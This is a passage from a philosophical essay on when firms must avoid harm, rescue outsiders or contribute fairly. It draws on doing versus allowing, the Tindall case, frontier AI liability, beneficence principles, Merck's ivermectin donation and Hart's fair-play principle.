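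Jonathan Bennett thought the distinction had no moral importance of its own. On his account, an agent brings about a harm if most of the ways she could have behaved would have avoided it, and it is hard to see why the number of alternatives should matter. He suggested that killing usually seems worse than letting someone die because it is usually easier to avoid. If he is right, the firm in the example has almost as much reason to spend the $15m as the $5m, because the costs per injury are similar. But his account has trouble with some simple cases. Howard-Snyder describes an assassin who shoots his victim while a second assassin waits to shoot if the first hesitates. The victim would have died whatever the first assassin did, in most cases, so on Bennett's account he seems merely to have let the victim die.

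Enabling harm is the hardest category to place. Foot treated it as a way of allowing harm, but someone who pulls a safety net from under a falling enemy seems to kill him. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat enabling as a separate category. They think people must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. This ranking is useful for judging firms, which often enable others to do harm.

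Fiery Cushman and colleagues report an experiment in which people's moral view of what someone did affected whether they classed it as doing or allowing. A person who already thinks badly of a firm may therefore class it as doing harm rather than allowing it. It's safer to establish who made, sold or removed what before deciding whom to blame.

### Harm compared with what?

Whether a measure avoids harm or provides a benefit depends on what people were already entitled to. Suppose a farmer's pesticide drifts into a neighbour's garden, and the farmer also cuts down a hedge that kept out road noise. Both acts leave the neighbour worse off. She was entitled to a garden free of the pesticide, but not to the hedge unless the farmer had promised to keep it. So he avoids harming her if he stops spraying, but provides a benefit if he replants the hedge.

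The way a firm describes a measure can hide whether it reduces a risk the firm itself creates. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described one plan as certain to save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble. When they described the same plan as one under which 400 people would die, only 22% did. Similarly, a firm can say that a fix "prevents 150 injuries" when it could just as accurately say that it will stop causing them.

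The baseline can change the answer a great deal. In the earlier example, the firm's machines injure 300 people a year. Suppose that if the firm had never existed, its customers would have bought a rival's machines, which would have injured 250. Suppose also that a careful firm's machines would injure 150, and that the law permits machines that injure up to 280.

| Baseline | Injuries on the baseline | Injuries this firm adds |
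|---|---|---|
| The world without the firm | 250 | 50 |
| The world with a careful firm | 150 | 150 |
| What the law requires | 280 | 20 |

*The world without the firm* gives the wrong result when somebody else would have done the same harm. Howard-Snyder imagines an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time, but Franz still killed the prisoner. Likewise, the firm can't subtract the 250 people its rival would have injured.

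English courts use a version of this baseline that avoids the problem of the rival. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police and another* (2024), the UK Supreme Court compared what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had never begun the activity. It gave the example of a driver who forgets the handbrake, so that the car rolls downhill into another vehicle. There would have been no damage without the whole activity of driving, even though forgetting the handbrake looks like a mere omission. On this comparison, all 300 injuries come from the firm's activity. But that doesn't mean the firm wrongs all 300 people, because even a careful driver sometimes hits someone.

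*The world with a careful firm* deals with this because it depends on what the firm should have done, and what other firms do isn't a reliable guide to that. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo the tug lost. If each injury costs its victim $100,000, the $5m fix prevents $15m of harm, and a careful firm would make it.

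But comparing costs may be too weak a standard. It would let the firm injure outsiders whenever doing so saved the firm more than they lost, which Quinn's argument is meant to rule out. A careful firm should presumably spend more than $100,000 to avoid causing a $100,000 injury, though it's hard to say how much more.

*What the law requires* is the easiest baseline to look up but the worst to rely on alone. If a firm lobbied successfully to raise the legal limit from 280 injuries to 300, by this baseline it would no longer count as harming anyone, although its machines would be no safer. A legal standard can give people reason to expect more, since they may plan around it, but weakening it doesn't make the injuries any less harmful.

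The careful firm is therefore the best baseline for deciding what a firm owes as harm avoidance, and on that baseline the firm owes the $5m fix. The other two baselines are still useful, because comparing with a world where nobody carried on the activity helps to show which risks are the firm's, and the law usually sets a minimum.

### Dangers that the firm created earlier

If a firm discovers a fault only after selling a million machines and keeps quiet, its silence could look like a failure to help, because the firm isn't doing anything now. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which a woman poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it in the afternoon. If she doesn't warn him, she allows her own earlier act to kill him.

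Nathan Hanna argues that this is neither ordinary harming nor ordinary failing to help. If she must choose between warning the man and saving five strangers from drowning, it seems she must warn him. But she may not drive over an unconscious person blocking the road, even to warn five people she has poisoned. Suppose the firm in the example could use its $5m to prevent either 150 injuries from its own machines or 350 from other companies' machines. If Hanna is right about the first case, the firm can't simply choose to prevent the larger number.

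Ingmar Persson objects that it is self-indulgent to care more about one's own violations of people's rights than about everyone else's. This would be a good criticism of a firm that cared only about keeping its record clean. But the people its machines will injure have a claim on the firm that other companies' victims don't have, and the firm can give priority to that claim without thinking about its record. It is less clear what the firm should do when the numbers are very unequal, such as five of its own victims against 5,000 of somebody else's.

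Jeff McMahan thinks that a person who withdraws protection merely allows harm if she provided it herself and it either needs more from her to keep working or isn't yet in operation. The valve firm would probably meet this test if it stopped updating its free tool, because the tool would need continuing work to keep up with new valves. Microsoft's fixes for Windows 10 also need continuing work, but they repair flaws in Microsoft's own program, so ending them leaves people exposed to a danger that Microsoft helped to create, even though it is criminals who exploit it.

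### When the firm helps a wrongdoer or makes a danger worse

Sometimes a firm adds to a danger that already exists. In an English case that the UK Supreme Court discusses, firefighters at a burning building turned off its sprinklers. The fire spread and destroyed the building, which would have survived with the sprinklers on. The fire brigade was liable although it hadn't started the fire. Another brigade was not liable when it couldn't find enough water to save a chapel, because the chapel would have burned down even if the brigade had never come.

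This suggests a way to divide responsibility when a firm's product helps a wrongdoer. Suppose criminals carry out 200 serious cyberattacks a year, and the number rises to 260 after an AI developer releases a model that can help them. The developer has contributed to the 60 extra attacks, so it must pay for reasonable safeguards against them as part of its duty not to harm, or at least not to enable harm. A duty to protect people from the other 200 needs a different justification, even if the same measure, such as giving defenders access to the model, would reduce all 260.

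Counting only extra attacks can understate what the developer did. If a rival's model would have given the criminals the same help, releasing this one may not have added any attacks. But the developer can't excuse itself by pointing to the rival, just as Franz can't excuse himself by pointing to Hans. The count can also understate the developer's part in the original 200 attacks if some of the criminals switch to its model and do more damage with it.

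It isn't obvious that the developer *enables* these attacks in the philosophers' sense, which usually means removing a barrier. A model that supplies a skill the criminal lacks does remove a barrier of a kind, but so does a chemistry textbook. Woollard argues that how the distinction applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that haven't developed yet. Even so, the developer isn't a bystander, because it built the model and chose to release it.

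### The law on rescue

The common law, the judge-made law of countries such as England and the United States, imposes no general duty to rescue. Abraham and Kendrick (2023) give the example of a driver who negligently hits a pedestrian and a bystander who doesn't help. Only the driver is subject to liability. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, courts presume a duty when someone's conduct creates a risk of physical harm (Stapleton 2009).

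The UK Supreme Court gives a list of exceptions drawn up by the lawyers Stelios Tofaris and Sandy Steel. A person may have to protect someone from a danger that he didn't create in four situations:

- He has assumed responsibility for protecting her. An ambulance service owed a duty to a woman with asthma after it accepted an emergency call, and it was liable for a delay that left her with brain damage.
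- He has done something that stops another person from protecting her.
- He has a special level of control over the source of the danger, as prison officers do over young offenders in their custody.
- His status creates an obligation to protect her.

*Tindall* was about the second of these. Early one morning in 2014, Martin Kendall skidded on black ice, climbed out of his car and waved at other drivers to slow down. Police officers arrived, put up a warning sign and cleared debris from the road. After Kendall left in an ambulance, the police took down their sign and left without dealing with the ice. Around 20 minutes later, another car skidded on the ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car, killing Tindall.

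The court accepted that a person who deters a rescuer can owe a duty to whoever needed rescuing. It treated this as one way of making matters worse, so the duty falls under the general rule and is not an exception to it. But Tindall's widow lost because the police knew of Kendall only as a victim and had no reason to know that he had been warning drivers.

A firm could do what the police did. Suppose volunteers are about to publish a fix for a dangerous flaw, and a company tells them not to bother because its own fix will be out on Friday. If the company then abandons its fix without telling them, people are less safe than if it had said nothing. The company has at least a moral duty to tell the volunteers it has stopped, in time for them to publish their own fix. It might also have a legal duty if its failure to tell them foreseeably led to physical injury.

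Firms also have duties about dangers they created without doing anything wrong. Under the American "continuing-risk rule", a person whose earlier conduct contributed to a risk must warn, protect or rescue the people it threatens. *The Paradox of Continuing Risk* (Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal, 2025) finds that 31 US jurisdictions have adopted the rule, meaning that at least one court in each has applied it and none has rejected it. But few cases apply the rule, according to a review in Jotwell, so it may make less practical difference than its wide acceptance suggests.

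A firm that has no legal duty may still have a moral one. The judges in *Tindall* called the officers' failure a "serious dereliction of their public duty" but dismissed the claim. They were deciding whether the police might have to pay compensation, which is a narrower question than whether the officers acted wrongly.

### Liability for frontier AI

Kierans and colleagues propose applying the law on dangerous industries to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. One of their precedents is that a nuclear plant's operator remains liable for harm a third party causes if the operator's security was inadequate. They infer that AI companies should be responsible for harm from their systems even when somebody else misuses them. But the precedent only supports holding a developer liable when it failed to take adequate precautions against the misuse. That fits the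 careful-firm baseline, under which a developer has to guard against foreseeable misuse but doesn't have to pay for every crime in which someone used its model.

Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force, because American courts can consider what would have been reasonable and not only what companies usually do. One such standard, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, suggests having a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. They think many AI companies lacked such a plan and so were already in breach of a duty of care. This is a prediction about how courts would reason, and even if it is right, an injured person would have to show that the missing plan led to her injury.

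Another proposal borrows from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of the American nuclear industry at the most insurance it can get. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a cap could encourage AI developers to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily, though they accept that it doesn't limit the harm itself. A cap also makes a firm's legal bill a poor measure of what it owes. If a developer's model has a 1% chance of causing a $100bn disaster and the cap is $10bn, its expected bill is $100m while the expected harm is $1bn. The developer still imposes the remaining $900m of expected harm on other people.

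To apply any of these rules, a court has to know whose risk led to the injury, and this can be difficult to establish with AI. When a patient suffers harm after a doctor follows an AI system's advice, it may be impossible to tell whether the doctor made a mistake or the system malfunctioned. Kierans and colleagues therefore want developers to keep detailed records of testing and risk decisions throughout development. The European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive would have given claimants access to some records of high-risk systems, but the EU abandoned it in 2025. Without such access, an injured outsider may have a good claim against a developer but be unable to prove it, because the developer holds the evidence.

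## Is there a duty to prevent serious harm?

If other companies made the failing valves and the firm's software plays no part in the leaks, the firm isn't harming the households, so any duty to build the valve tool must have another basis. In a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, Nien-hê Hsieh named rescue and fairness as two principles that may justify corporate assistance in special circumstances. The simpler argument, from rescue, is that people are in serious danger, the firm can help them, and helping would be a small burden compared with what they stand to lose.

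Some philosophers reject this argument at the start. Bernard Gert held that morality requires people not to cause harm but only encourages them to prevent it, unless they have a job or some other role that requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* contrasts this with the mainstream view that helping is sometimes obligatory too. Gert's view is hard to reconcile with Peter Singer's best-known example, in which a lecturer on his way to class passes a child drowning in a shallow pond. If he wades in, he'll get soaked and have to cancel the class. Most people think he must save the child, although he has no role that requires it. In France he might go to prison if he didn't. *Sustainability, Public Health, and the Corporate Duty to Assist* (Friedland, 2015) quotes an article of the penal code that punishes wilful failure to help a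 person in danger, when helping carries no risk, with five years in prison and a €75,000 fine.

### How much must a rescuer give up?

The pond case shows only that people must make small sacrifices to save a life. In 1972, Singer drew a much larger conclusion from it. On his strong principle, people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. A well-off person must therefore keep giving to people in need until another gift would cause her as much suffering as it relieved. His weak principle requires people to prevent very bad things only when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Later he suggested asking the public for something like 10% of their income. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still held the strong principle but thought this request would be the most productive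 one to advocate.

T. M. Scanlon's rescue principle limits how much a person must sacrifice to prevent harm. *Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health* quotes him as holding that if a person can prevent something very bad "by making only a slight (or even moderate) sacrifice", it would be wrong not to.

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who write on medical ethics, are more cautious. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia gives, a person has a duty to help someone else when five conditions hold:

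- The other person risks significant loss of, or damage to, a basic interest.
- The helper's action is necessary to prevent this, alone or together with what others do.
- The action is likely to succeed.
- It doesn't present significant risks, costs or burdens to the helper.
- The expected benefit outweighs any burden the helper is likely to bear.

To apply these principles to the valve tool, suppose the $40m of expected loss consists of four expected deaths, counted at $10m each. The tool would cost the firm a net $9m. That is 3% of a year's profit for a firm that makes $300m, 15% for one that makes $60m, and 90% for one that makes $10m.

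| Must the firm build the tool? | Profit of $300m | Profit of $60m | Profit of $10m |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Singer, strong** | Yes, unless the money would do more good elsewhere | The same | The same, unless the loss would do comparable damage to the people who bear it |
| **Singer, weak** | Probably | Depends on what else the money would have paid for | Probably not |
| **Scanlon** | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
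| **Beauchamp and Childress** | Yes, if the tool is necessary and likely to work | Probably not | No |

Scanlon's principle would require the middle firm to build the tool because 15% of a year's profit is a moderate sacrifice, but Beauchamp and Childress's would not, because that is also a significant cost. Beauchamp and Childress also explicitly require that the firm's help be necessary, so even the richest firm needn't build the tool if inspectors would find the failing valves anyway. The other principles presumably imply the same, since the firm can't prevent deaths that weren't going to happen.

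The tool costs $9m and would prevent four deaths, which is $2.25m per death prevented. The best health charities in poor countries can probably save a life for a few thousand dollars. If the firm has only $9m to give, the exception in the first row applies, because spending the money on the tool means giving up more than a thousand other lives, which are certainly of comparable moral importance. So Singer's strong principle, the most demanding of the four, gives the least support to building this tool. A campaigner who appeals to it on behalf of the households may find that it supports spending the money on malaria nets instead.

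Beauchamp and Childress's limit on what a rescuer must sacrifice looks too low. *Rescuing the duty to rescue* (Rulli and Millum, 2014) describes a man who can save a child caught on a railway line only by pushing his expensive sports car in front of the train. Many people think he must do it, even though losing the car would be a significant sacrifice. Doctors can also have a duty to warn a patient's relatives about an infectious disease, even at the risk of legal action for breaching confidentiality.

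All these principles were meant for individuals, and it isn't obvious what counts as a sacrifice for a company. A person who gives up 15% of her income may miss holidays or move to a smaller flat. When a company gives up 15% of its profit, any sacrifice falls on the people connected with it. If 90,000 shareholders split the $9m loss equally, each loses $100, which is slight by anyone's standard. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* proposes a "collective duty of easy rescue" for cases in which many people can together provide a large benefit if each makes a small sacrifice. But a saver may own shares in 500 companies through her pension, and if each company found one such tool a year and she lost $100 each time, she would lose $50,000 a year. The $100 is therefore a small sacrifice only if such demands are fairly rare. Whether managers may spend her $100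 at all is a separate question about their role.

A firm might also try to avoid the duty by not finding out what it could do. The lecturer sees the child without looking for her, but the valve firm will learn about the tool only if an engineer spends time on the idea. *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings* defends a moderate duty to look for people to rescue. The duty applies only when the burden of looking is reasonable and the expected benefit is large by comparison, so it doesn't require anyone to spend her life patrolling riverbanks. But if a $50,000 study had a one-in-ten chance of leading to a tool worth $28m to society, a large firm with the right engineers could hardly claim that the study was an unreasonable burden.

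### Which firms, and which people in need?

Even a duty limited to cheap rescues can cover a large number of people. Rulli and Millum point out that researchers in Africa who give malaria drugs to their study participants could treat many of the participants' neighbours just as cheaply, or send the money to sick children in another country. Writers on business ethics have tried to narrow the duty by asking what connects a particular firm to particular people.

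For Thomas Dunfee, the connection is a rare ability to help. In *Do Firms with Unique Competencies for Rescuing Victims of Human Catastrophes Have Special Obligations?*, Dunfee (2006) argues that a firm with a unique competence to rescue the victims of a human catastrophe must put substantial resources into its best efforts to help them. He was writing about drug companies and AIDS in sub-Saharan Africa. The firm must spend at least the largest of four amounts: what it spent on social initiatives last year, its five-year trend, its industry's average and the national average. Severe financial difficulty may justify spending less. If these amounts are $2m, $2.4m, $4m and $3m for the valve firm, it must spend at least $4m, which would not cover the tool's $9m shortfall in a single year.

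Stepan Wood thinks a company has a duty to promote human rights where it has "leverage", which means having a morally significant connection with the people violating the rights or with the victims, and being able to improve matters at a reasonable cost to itself. The ability to help isn't enough without a connection, and Wood considers it absurd that a prosperous Canadian company with no operations, suppliers, shareholders or customers in Cambodia would have a responsibility to help Cambodian children simply because it can.

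Ó Laoghaire (2022), in *Why (Some) Corporations Have Positive Duties to (Some of) the Global Poor*, objects that both of these limits are ad hoc. Dunfee calculates what a firm owes partly from what firms usually give, which has no clear bearing on how strong the victims' claims are. He also doesn't explain why AIDS patients can demand a great deal from the few companies able to treat them while starving people can demand nothing from the many companies able to feed them. Wood doesn't explain why violations of human rights create demanding duties when equally serious everyday deprivation doesn't. Ó Laoghaire also asks why the Canadian company may ignore the Cambodian children and spend its money on something trivial if it knows about them and nobody else is helping them.

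The objection to Dunfee's formula seems right. If every company in an industry halved its social budget, the industry average would fall, and the amount each company owed might fall too, although no victim would be better off. The formula also sets the same minimum whether a catastrophe threatens 1,000 people or a million. Dunfee's emphasis on unique competence is easier to defend, because it matters to a victim whether anyone else can help her. The objection to Wood is only partly right. A company that buys from a factory where guards beat the workers may be contributing to the abuse. If it is, it owes more than a stranger does because of its part in the harm, even if strangers also have duties to help.

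### Dependence

Ó Laoghaire's own account begins with how much one party depends on another to meet its needs. Dependence is strong when the need is a core one and the other party is hard to replace, and weak if either condition is missing. A man with a serious head wound who asks for a lift to hospital has a much stronger claim than a man who wants a lift there to surprise his husband at work.

*Core needs* are the things most people require for a decent life without considerable dysfunction. They include food, physical safety, and whatever a person needs to live decently in her own society, such as enough education to get by in it. Ó Laoghaire ranks shortfalls by gravity, which is how much harm will follow, and urgency, which is how soon, but he doesn't rank one core need above another in principle. A woman stranded in the desert needs food as much as water, but her need for water is more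 urgent.

*How hard a firm is to replace* depends on its abilities, how near it is and sometimes whether it knows about the danger, but not on whether it is willing to help. A man at the bottom of a well still depends on the only passer-by even if she would rather not help him. If she walks off, the duty passes to whoever is next best placed. Friedland similarly makes a company's duty to assist proportional to how uniquely placed it is to help without undue risk to itself. But he applies this to obesity and climate change, where many of the companies he has in mind sell the food or burn the fuel, so their duties would rest at least partly on the harm they do.

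The households near the plants have a core need for safety from leaks. They depend heavily on the valve firm if only its engineers know how to detect failing valves of every make, and much less if three competitors could build the same tool. A firm can also make itself harder to replace. Ó Laoghaire gives the example of an internet provider, which owes a household nothing in particular until the household signs up and stops looking for alternatives. If the valve firm announced the tool and its competitors then dropped their own projects, the households would depend on the firm in a way they hadn't before.

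Ó Laoghaire's account is less demanding than Singer's. A company may have to choose between a less serious core need near its offices and a more serious one far away, as when a Canadian company chooses between its own community and children in Cambodia. Closeness then favors the community while seriousness favors the children, and Ó Laoghaire accepts that his account may give no clear answer. Unlike Wood, he thinks the company must not ignore the children, but he doesn't think it must always put them first.

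### Where Ó Laoghaire sets the limit

Ó Laoghaire limits the duty according to who else depends on the firm. Most people accept that parents may save for their children's future even though a stranger could use the money now. Similarly, in his view, a company may refuse a request for help if agreeing would endanger its ability to keep meeting the core needs of people who already depend on it strongly. These are usually its workers, who need their wages and often the standing that comes with having a job. The company has to stay reliably profitable to protect them, so robustly profitable companies owe outsiders more than struggling ones do. Shareholders usually count for less than workers because the company's performance affects most of them only marginally.

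This is less arbitrary than a limit based on custom, because a core need that one firm is well placed to meet both creates the outsiders' claim and limits it. Rulli and Millum defend a similar limit for governments and other institutions that share out benefits among their members. An institution that pays for one very expensive rescue may be unfair to its other members, who have claims on the same resources. But Rulli and Millum also use membership to decide whom an institution must rescue. Applied to a company, that test would leave the neighbours with no claim.

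Ó Laoghaire's limit protects some firms too much. Suppose a company with thin margins could prevent the deaths of five neighbours for $1m, but would probably have to lay off ten people, most of whom would find similar work within six months. He allows the company to put its workers' core needs first even when an outsider's need is more serious. He does say that workers depend less on their employer if they have a decent social safety net or skills in demand, which would weaken the company's case here. But whether it must prevent the deaths would then depend on how much its workers need that particular job, even though the neighbours' need is much more important either way.

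The limit may hardly constrain very profitable firms. Imagine a software company that makes $500m a year and could secure its workers' core needs with $100m. Its engineers could also find other jobs within weeks. The workers' claims then don't protect the remaining $400m, and the company may have to spend all of it if enough outsiders strongly depend on the company. Ó Laoghaire could reply that such dependence is rare because most needs have several possible suppliers. That may be true of food or money, but it's less obviously true of specialised protective measures, which often require data or skills that only one company has.

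The philosopher Brian Berkey, by contrast, thinks a company needn't keep well-off workers, and may even have a duty not to, if worse-off people could do the job better. Ó Laoghaire answers that people who work together for years may reasonably show each other some loyalty, and that morality hardly ever requires someone to give up the job she has built her life on. This is a good reason for a firm not to sacrifice its workers' livelihoods lightly, but it doesn't show that only their interests can limit what it must do. An account that also counted the interests of savers and future customers would be less tidy but probably closer to the truth.

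### Can a firm owe anyone a good that everyone gets?

Suppose the firm ought to build the tool. It might still be that it doesn't owe the tool to the households, for two reasons.

The first reason is that beneficence is often a wide duty. Kant thought everyone must help others according to their means, but that nobody could say in the abstract how much. If the firm may fund a burns unit instead, no household can insist on the tool. The second reason is that nobody knows whom the tool would save, so it is hard to say in advance whom the firm would be failing if it didn't build it. After a year without leaks, no family can say that it would have been injured without the tool.

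The worry about unknown victims is the easier one to answer. The firm doesn't know who will be injured, but it knows that the people at risk are those in 40,000 households with known addresses. If they have a claim, it is to have their risk reduced now, and the firm can fail to meet it even if the valves happen to hold. A driver who speeds round a blind corner wrongs whoever is on the other side, without knowing who that is. A software company that withholds a security fix could likewise wrong its users, because "anyone who runs this program" is specific enough for the company to owe those people something.

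A person could have a personal claim to a good even if the firm can't give it to her alone. Suppose the firm had promised the tool to one household and could keep that promise only by protecting the whole street. The neighbours would benefit without having any claim, and if the household released the firm from its promise, the firm would no longer owe it anything. If all 40,000 households had such a claim, each could give up its own without affecting the others' claims.

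These points show who would have the claim if there were one, but not that anyone has it. The driver himself endangers the people round the corner, and in the second case the firm made a promise. Being at risk can't by itself give the households a claim to the firm's help, because they would then have one against every company in the world.

One reply to the worry about choice is to distinguish two duties. *Distributive justice and beneficence* describes an imperfect duty to contribute substantially to people in need over a lifetime, which lets a person decide how and when, and a perfect duty of rescue, which requires everyone to provide large benefits when the sacrifice is small enough. The lecturer can't leave the child in the pond just because he gave generously to a hospital last week. Ó Laoghaire cites Snyder's argument that wide duties of beneficence become strict when people come to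 depend on each other in certain relationships. Likewise, the firm has less room to choose the more the households depend on it, and perhaps only this firm can build the tool, whereas anyone with money can pay for a burns unit.

The firm can again choose which tool to build if it alone could build two equally useful ones but can afford only one. *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* argues similarly, in the case of medical data, that a duty of easy rescue gives weaker support to any one act when there are several ways to meet it. *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, which defends a duty to take part in medical research, accepts that there is an obligation to support "all sorts of public goods" and that people with competing obligations must set priorities. A firm with many protective measures it could publish must also set priorities.

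A duty that leaves the firm no choice isn't necessarily owed to someone, since the duty to spare the redwood is narrow but undirected. The households' case is strongest if both replies work together. They are particular people whose lives are at risk, and only this firm can realistically protect them, at a cost it can bear. The child in the pond is in the same position, and it seems right that the lecturer wrongs *her* by walking past, even though they have never met. The resemblance weakens as competitors become able to build the tool, or as the group at risk grows to include nearly everyone, and it becomes more accurate to say that the firm merely ought to do something.

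### One hundred deaths or one

Protective measures often reduce a small risk for many people, and philosophers disagree about how to compare this with saving one person from certain death. Suppose ten million people each face a one-in-100,000 risk of dying from a danger that a firm did nothing to create. About 100 of them will die. The firm could remove the danger for $50m, which is $500,000 per death prevented, or $5 per person protected. American regulators usually value preventing one death at more than $10m, so the measure is cheap by their standard.

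For the same $50m, the firm could instead rescue one trapped miner who will otherwise certainly die. It can't afford both.

A person who adds up risks will choose to protect the ten million people, because 100 expected deaths are worse than one. She would do so even if rescuing the miner cost only $1m, as long as spending the same amount on the wider danger would prevent two deaths.

Someone who compares individual claims may choose to rescue the miner. Scanlon's moral theory tests a principle by whether any one person could reasonably reject it, so many small complaints can't combine to outweigh a large one. If the firm rescues the miner, each of the ten million can complain only of being left with a one-in-100,000 risk. If it doesn't, the miner dies, so his complaint is about 100,000 times as strong as any of theirs.

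Comparing claims one by one has an odder result when there is no miner. Suppose the $50m comes from 50,000 shareholders, who lose $1,000 each. Hardly anyone would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death, which would mean valuing their life at $100m. Each shareholder therefore has a stronger complaint about paying than each outsider has about the danger, so the firm is allowed to leave 100 people to die. But if ten million shareholders paid $5 each, the outsiders would have the stronger complaints and the firm would have to remove the danger, although the total cost and the number of lives would be the same.

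One solution is to consider complaints after the event. If the risks are independent, it is practically certain that somebody will die. About 100 people could then complain of losing their lives, and no shareholder's loss of $1,000 compares with that. The miner's complaint would be as strong as any one of theirs, but presumably the greater number should prevail. However, a theory that considers only complaints after the event forbids too much. A national postal service will eventually run over and kill somebody, and no customer's benefit from her letters compares with a life, yet it isn't wrong to deliver the post.

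This version also depends on how the danger is spread. Suppose there were instead a one-in-100,000 chance of a single disaster that would kill all ten million people. The expected number of deaths would still be 100, so someone who adds up risks would treat the two dangers alike. But there would be a 99.999% chance that nobody died, so waiting to see who can complain would almost certainly turn up nobody.

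People's sympathies are usually with the miner. The ethicist Albert Jonsen called this the "rule of rescue" in 1986, and *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* quotes his worry that the imperative to rescue can become a compulsion, "more instinctive than rational". In 1987, a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, Coby Howard, died after Oregon's public health insurance refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant. The case caused widespread outrage, but the state eventually gave priority to covering more people over paying for expensive procedures for a few. Rulli and Millum argue that being able to identify a victim is no moral reason to favour him. A rescuer needn't know the drowning child's name, and visitors to Calcutta can see and single out hungry children without usually thinking that they must feed them. They conclude that people are moved by how noticeable the need is.

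Their argument undermines the preference for a named victim, but the miner's claim rests on the fact that he faces certain death while each of the others faces a very small risk. A better reply on behalf of the ten million is that the miner might have been any one of them. Before the accident, each of them had a one-in-ten-million chance of being the person who got trapped and a one-in-100,000 chance of being killed by the wider danger. Everybody, including the miner, would then have wanted the firm to deal with the wider danger. Small risks also accumulate. If firms ignored 1,000 dangers of this size, each person's chance of dying from one of them would be about 1%, which would give everyone a serious complaint.

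A firm setting its safety budget in advance should add up the risks. It is harder to tell a manager to ignore a man who is already underground, and a firm might reasonably keep some money for emergencies. Even if the total risk is high enough that the firm ought to spend the $50m, it doesn't necessarily seriously wrong any one of the ten million people by refusing, because each would have gained so little from the measure.

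### Merck and river blindness

Merck's decision to give away ivermectin is the usual example of a company going beyond its duty. But Merck made two decisions about ten years apart, and they need different assessments.

Blackflies spread the parasitic worm that causes river blindness. The adult worms live for ten years or more, and their larvae cause severe itching and, eventually, blindness. When Merck decided in the late 1970s to develop the drug for people, it knew only that the drug worked in animals and might work on this worm.

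By 1987 Merck knew from trials in people, which began in Senegal in 1981, that a single dose of ivermectin cleared most of the larvae for months. The drug didn't kill the adult worms, so people would need it about once a year for well over a decade. Merck had already paid for the research, and it had been selling ivermectin for animals since 1981. It looked for governments or aid agencies to buy the human version but found none. That October it promised to give the drug to everyone who needed it, for as long as they needed it.

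Since then, the programme has provided several billion treatments, including some for lymphatic filariasis, another disease caused by worms. By early 2025, the World Health Organization had verified that Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Guatemala and Niger had eliminated river blindness. Merck shares the credit with the health workers and village volunteers who handed out the tablets. Spraying against blackflies had also reduced the disease in parts of West Africa before the donation began.

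Developing the drug probably went beyond Merck's duty. Success was uncertain and the cost was significant, so two of Beauchamp and Childress's conditions weren't met. Scanlon's principle might have required development if Merck was rich enough for the cost to be moderate, but the principle is about preventing something very bad, which makes it hard to apply when nobody knows whether the attempt will work. On Ó Laoghaire's account, Merck was under at least some pressure to go ahead, because sight is a core need and no other company had the compound. Under Singer's strong principle, Merck would first have had to ask whether the money could do more good spent on vaccines.

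In 1987, the case for a duty was much stronger. The drug worked, Merck had already spent the research money, and the cost of making more tablets was small compared with the benefit of saving people's sight. If Merck had withheld the drug because nobody would pay, it would have done something close to leaving the child in the pond. But it could have met a duty of rescue in other ways, such as licensing the drug to another manufacturer for free. Its promise to supply any quantity forever, to people in dozens of countries, went beyond what any of these principles clearly required.

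If finishing a drug gives a company a duty to donate it, and abandoning the drug early doesn't, a cautious company will leave compounds like ivermectin undeveloped. The better response is to accept that companies also have some duty at the earlier stage, which they might meet by telling others what they have found or by handing over a compound they don't intend to develop. Denying that Merck had a duty even in 1987 would also remove the incentive to abandon drugs early, but it would excuse a company for withholding a cheap cure from people who were going blind.

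The promise also changed what Merck owes. Health ministries built their programmes around the tablets, and other companies and donors had less reason to develop a replacement. If Merck stopped now, the surviving adult worms in a district halfway through its years of treatment would produce more larvae, and the disease could return. The people there would have a complaint against Merck that they didn't have in 1978, because they relied on Merck after it told them they could.

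## Does fairness require the firm to contribute?

An argument from fairness is based on what the firm has received from other people's efforts, whereas the argument from rescue is based on what outsiders need. If four companies have paid for something that makes their industry safer, and a fifth benefits without paying, the four can object even if nobody is in danger.

### The principle of fair play

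The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle behind this objection in 1955. He held that when people restrict their liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited from their restraint. Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, gives the example of a community that keeps up its water pressure by banning lawn-watering in the evening. On Hart's account, a resident who enjoys the pressure owes it to the neighbours who follow the ban to leave his own sprinkler off, even though he never promised to.

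John Rawls's 1964 version is narrower than Hart's. The scheme must be just, benefit everyone who takes part, and need the cooperation of nearly everyone. The person must also have *accepted* its benefits, whereas Hart required only that the person had benefited.

Simmons agrees with Rawls about acceptance but thinks some of his other conditions are too strict. Even if the water pressure would hold up with half the sprinklers running, a resident who watered his lawn would be taking advantage of those who didn't. The scheme also doesn't have to be entirely just. Someone who gets a small share of the benefits still owes some of the work, though perhaps only a small share.

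Hart and Rawls hoped that fairness could explain why citizens must obey the law. Rawls later gave up this explanation because people can't refuse the benefits of living under a state. Many protective measures raise the same difficulty, since they also provide benefits that recipients can't refuse.

### Nozick's loudspeakers

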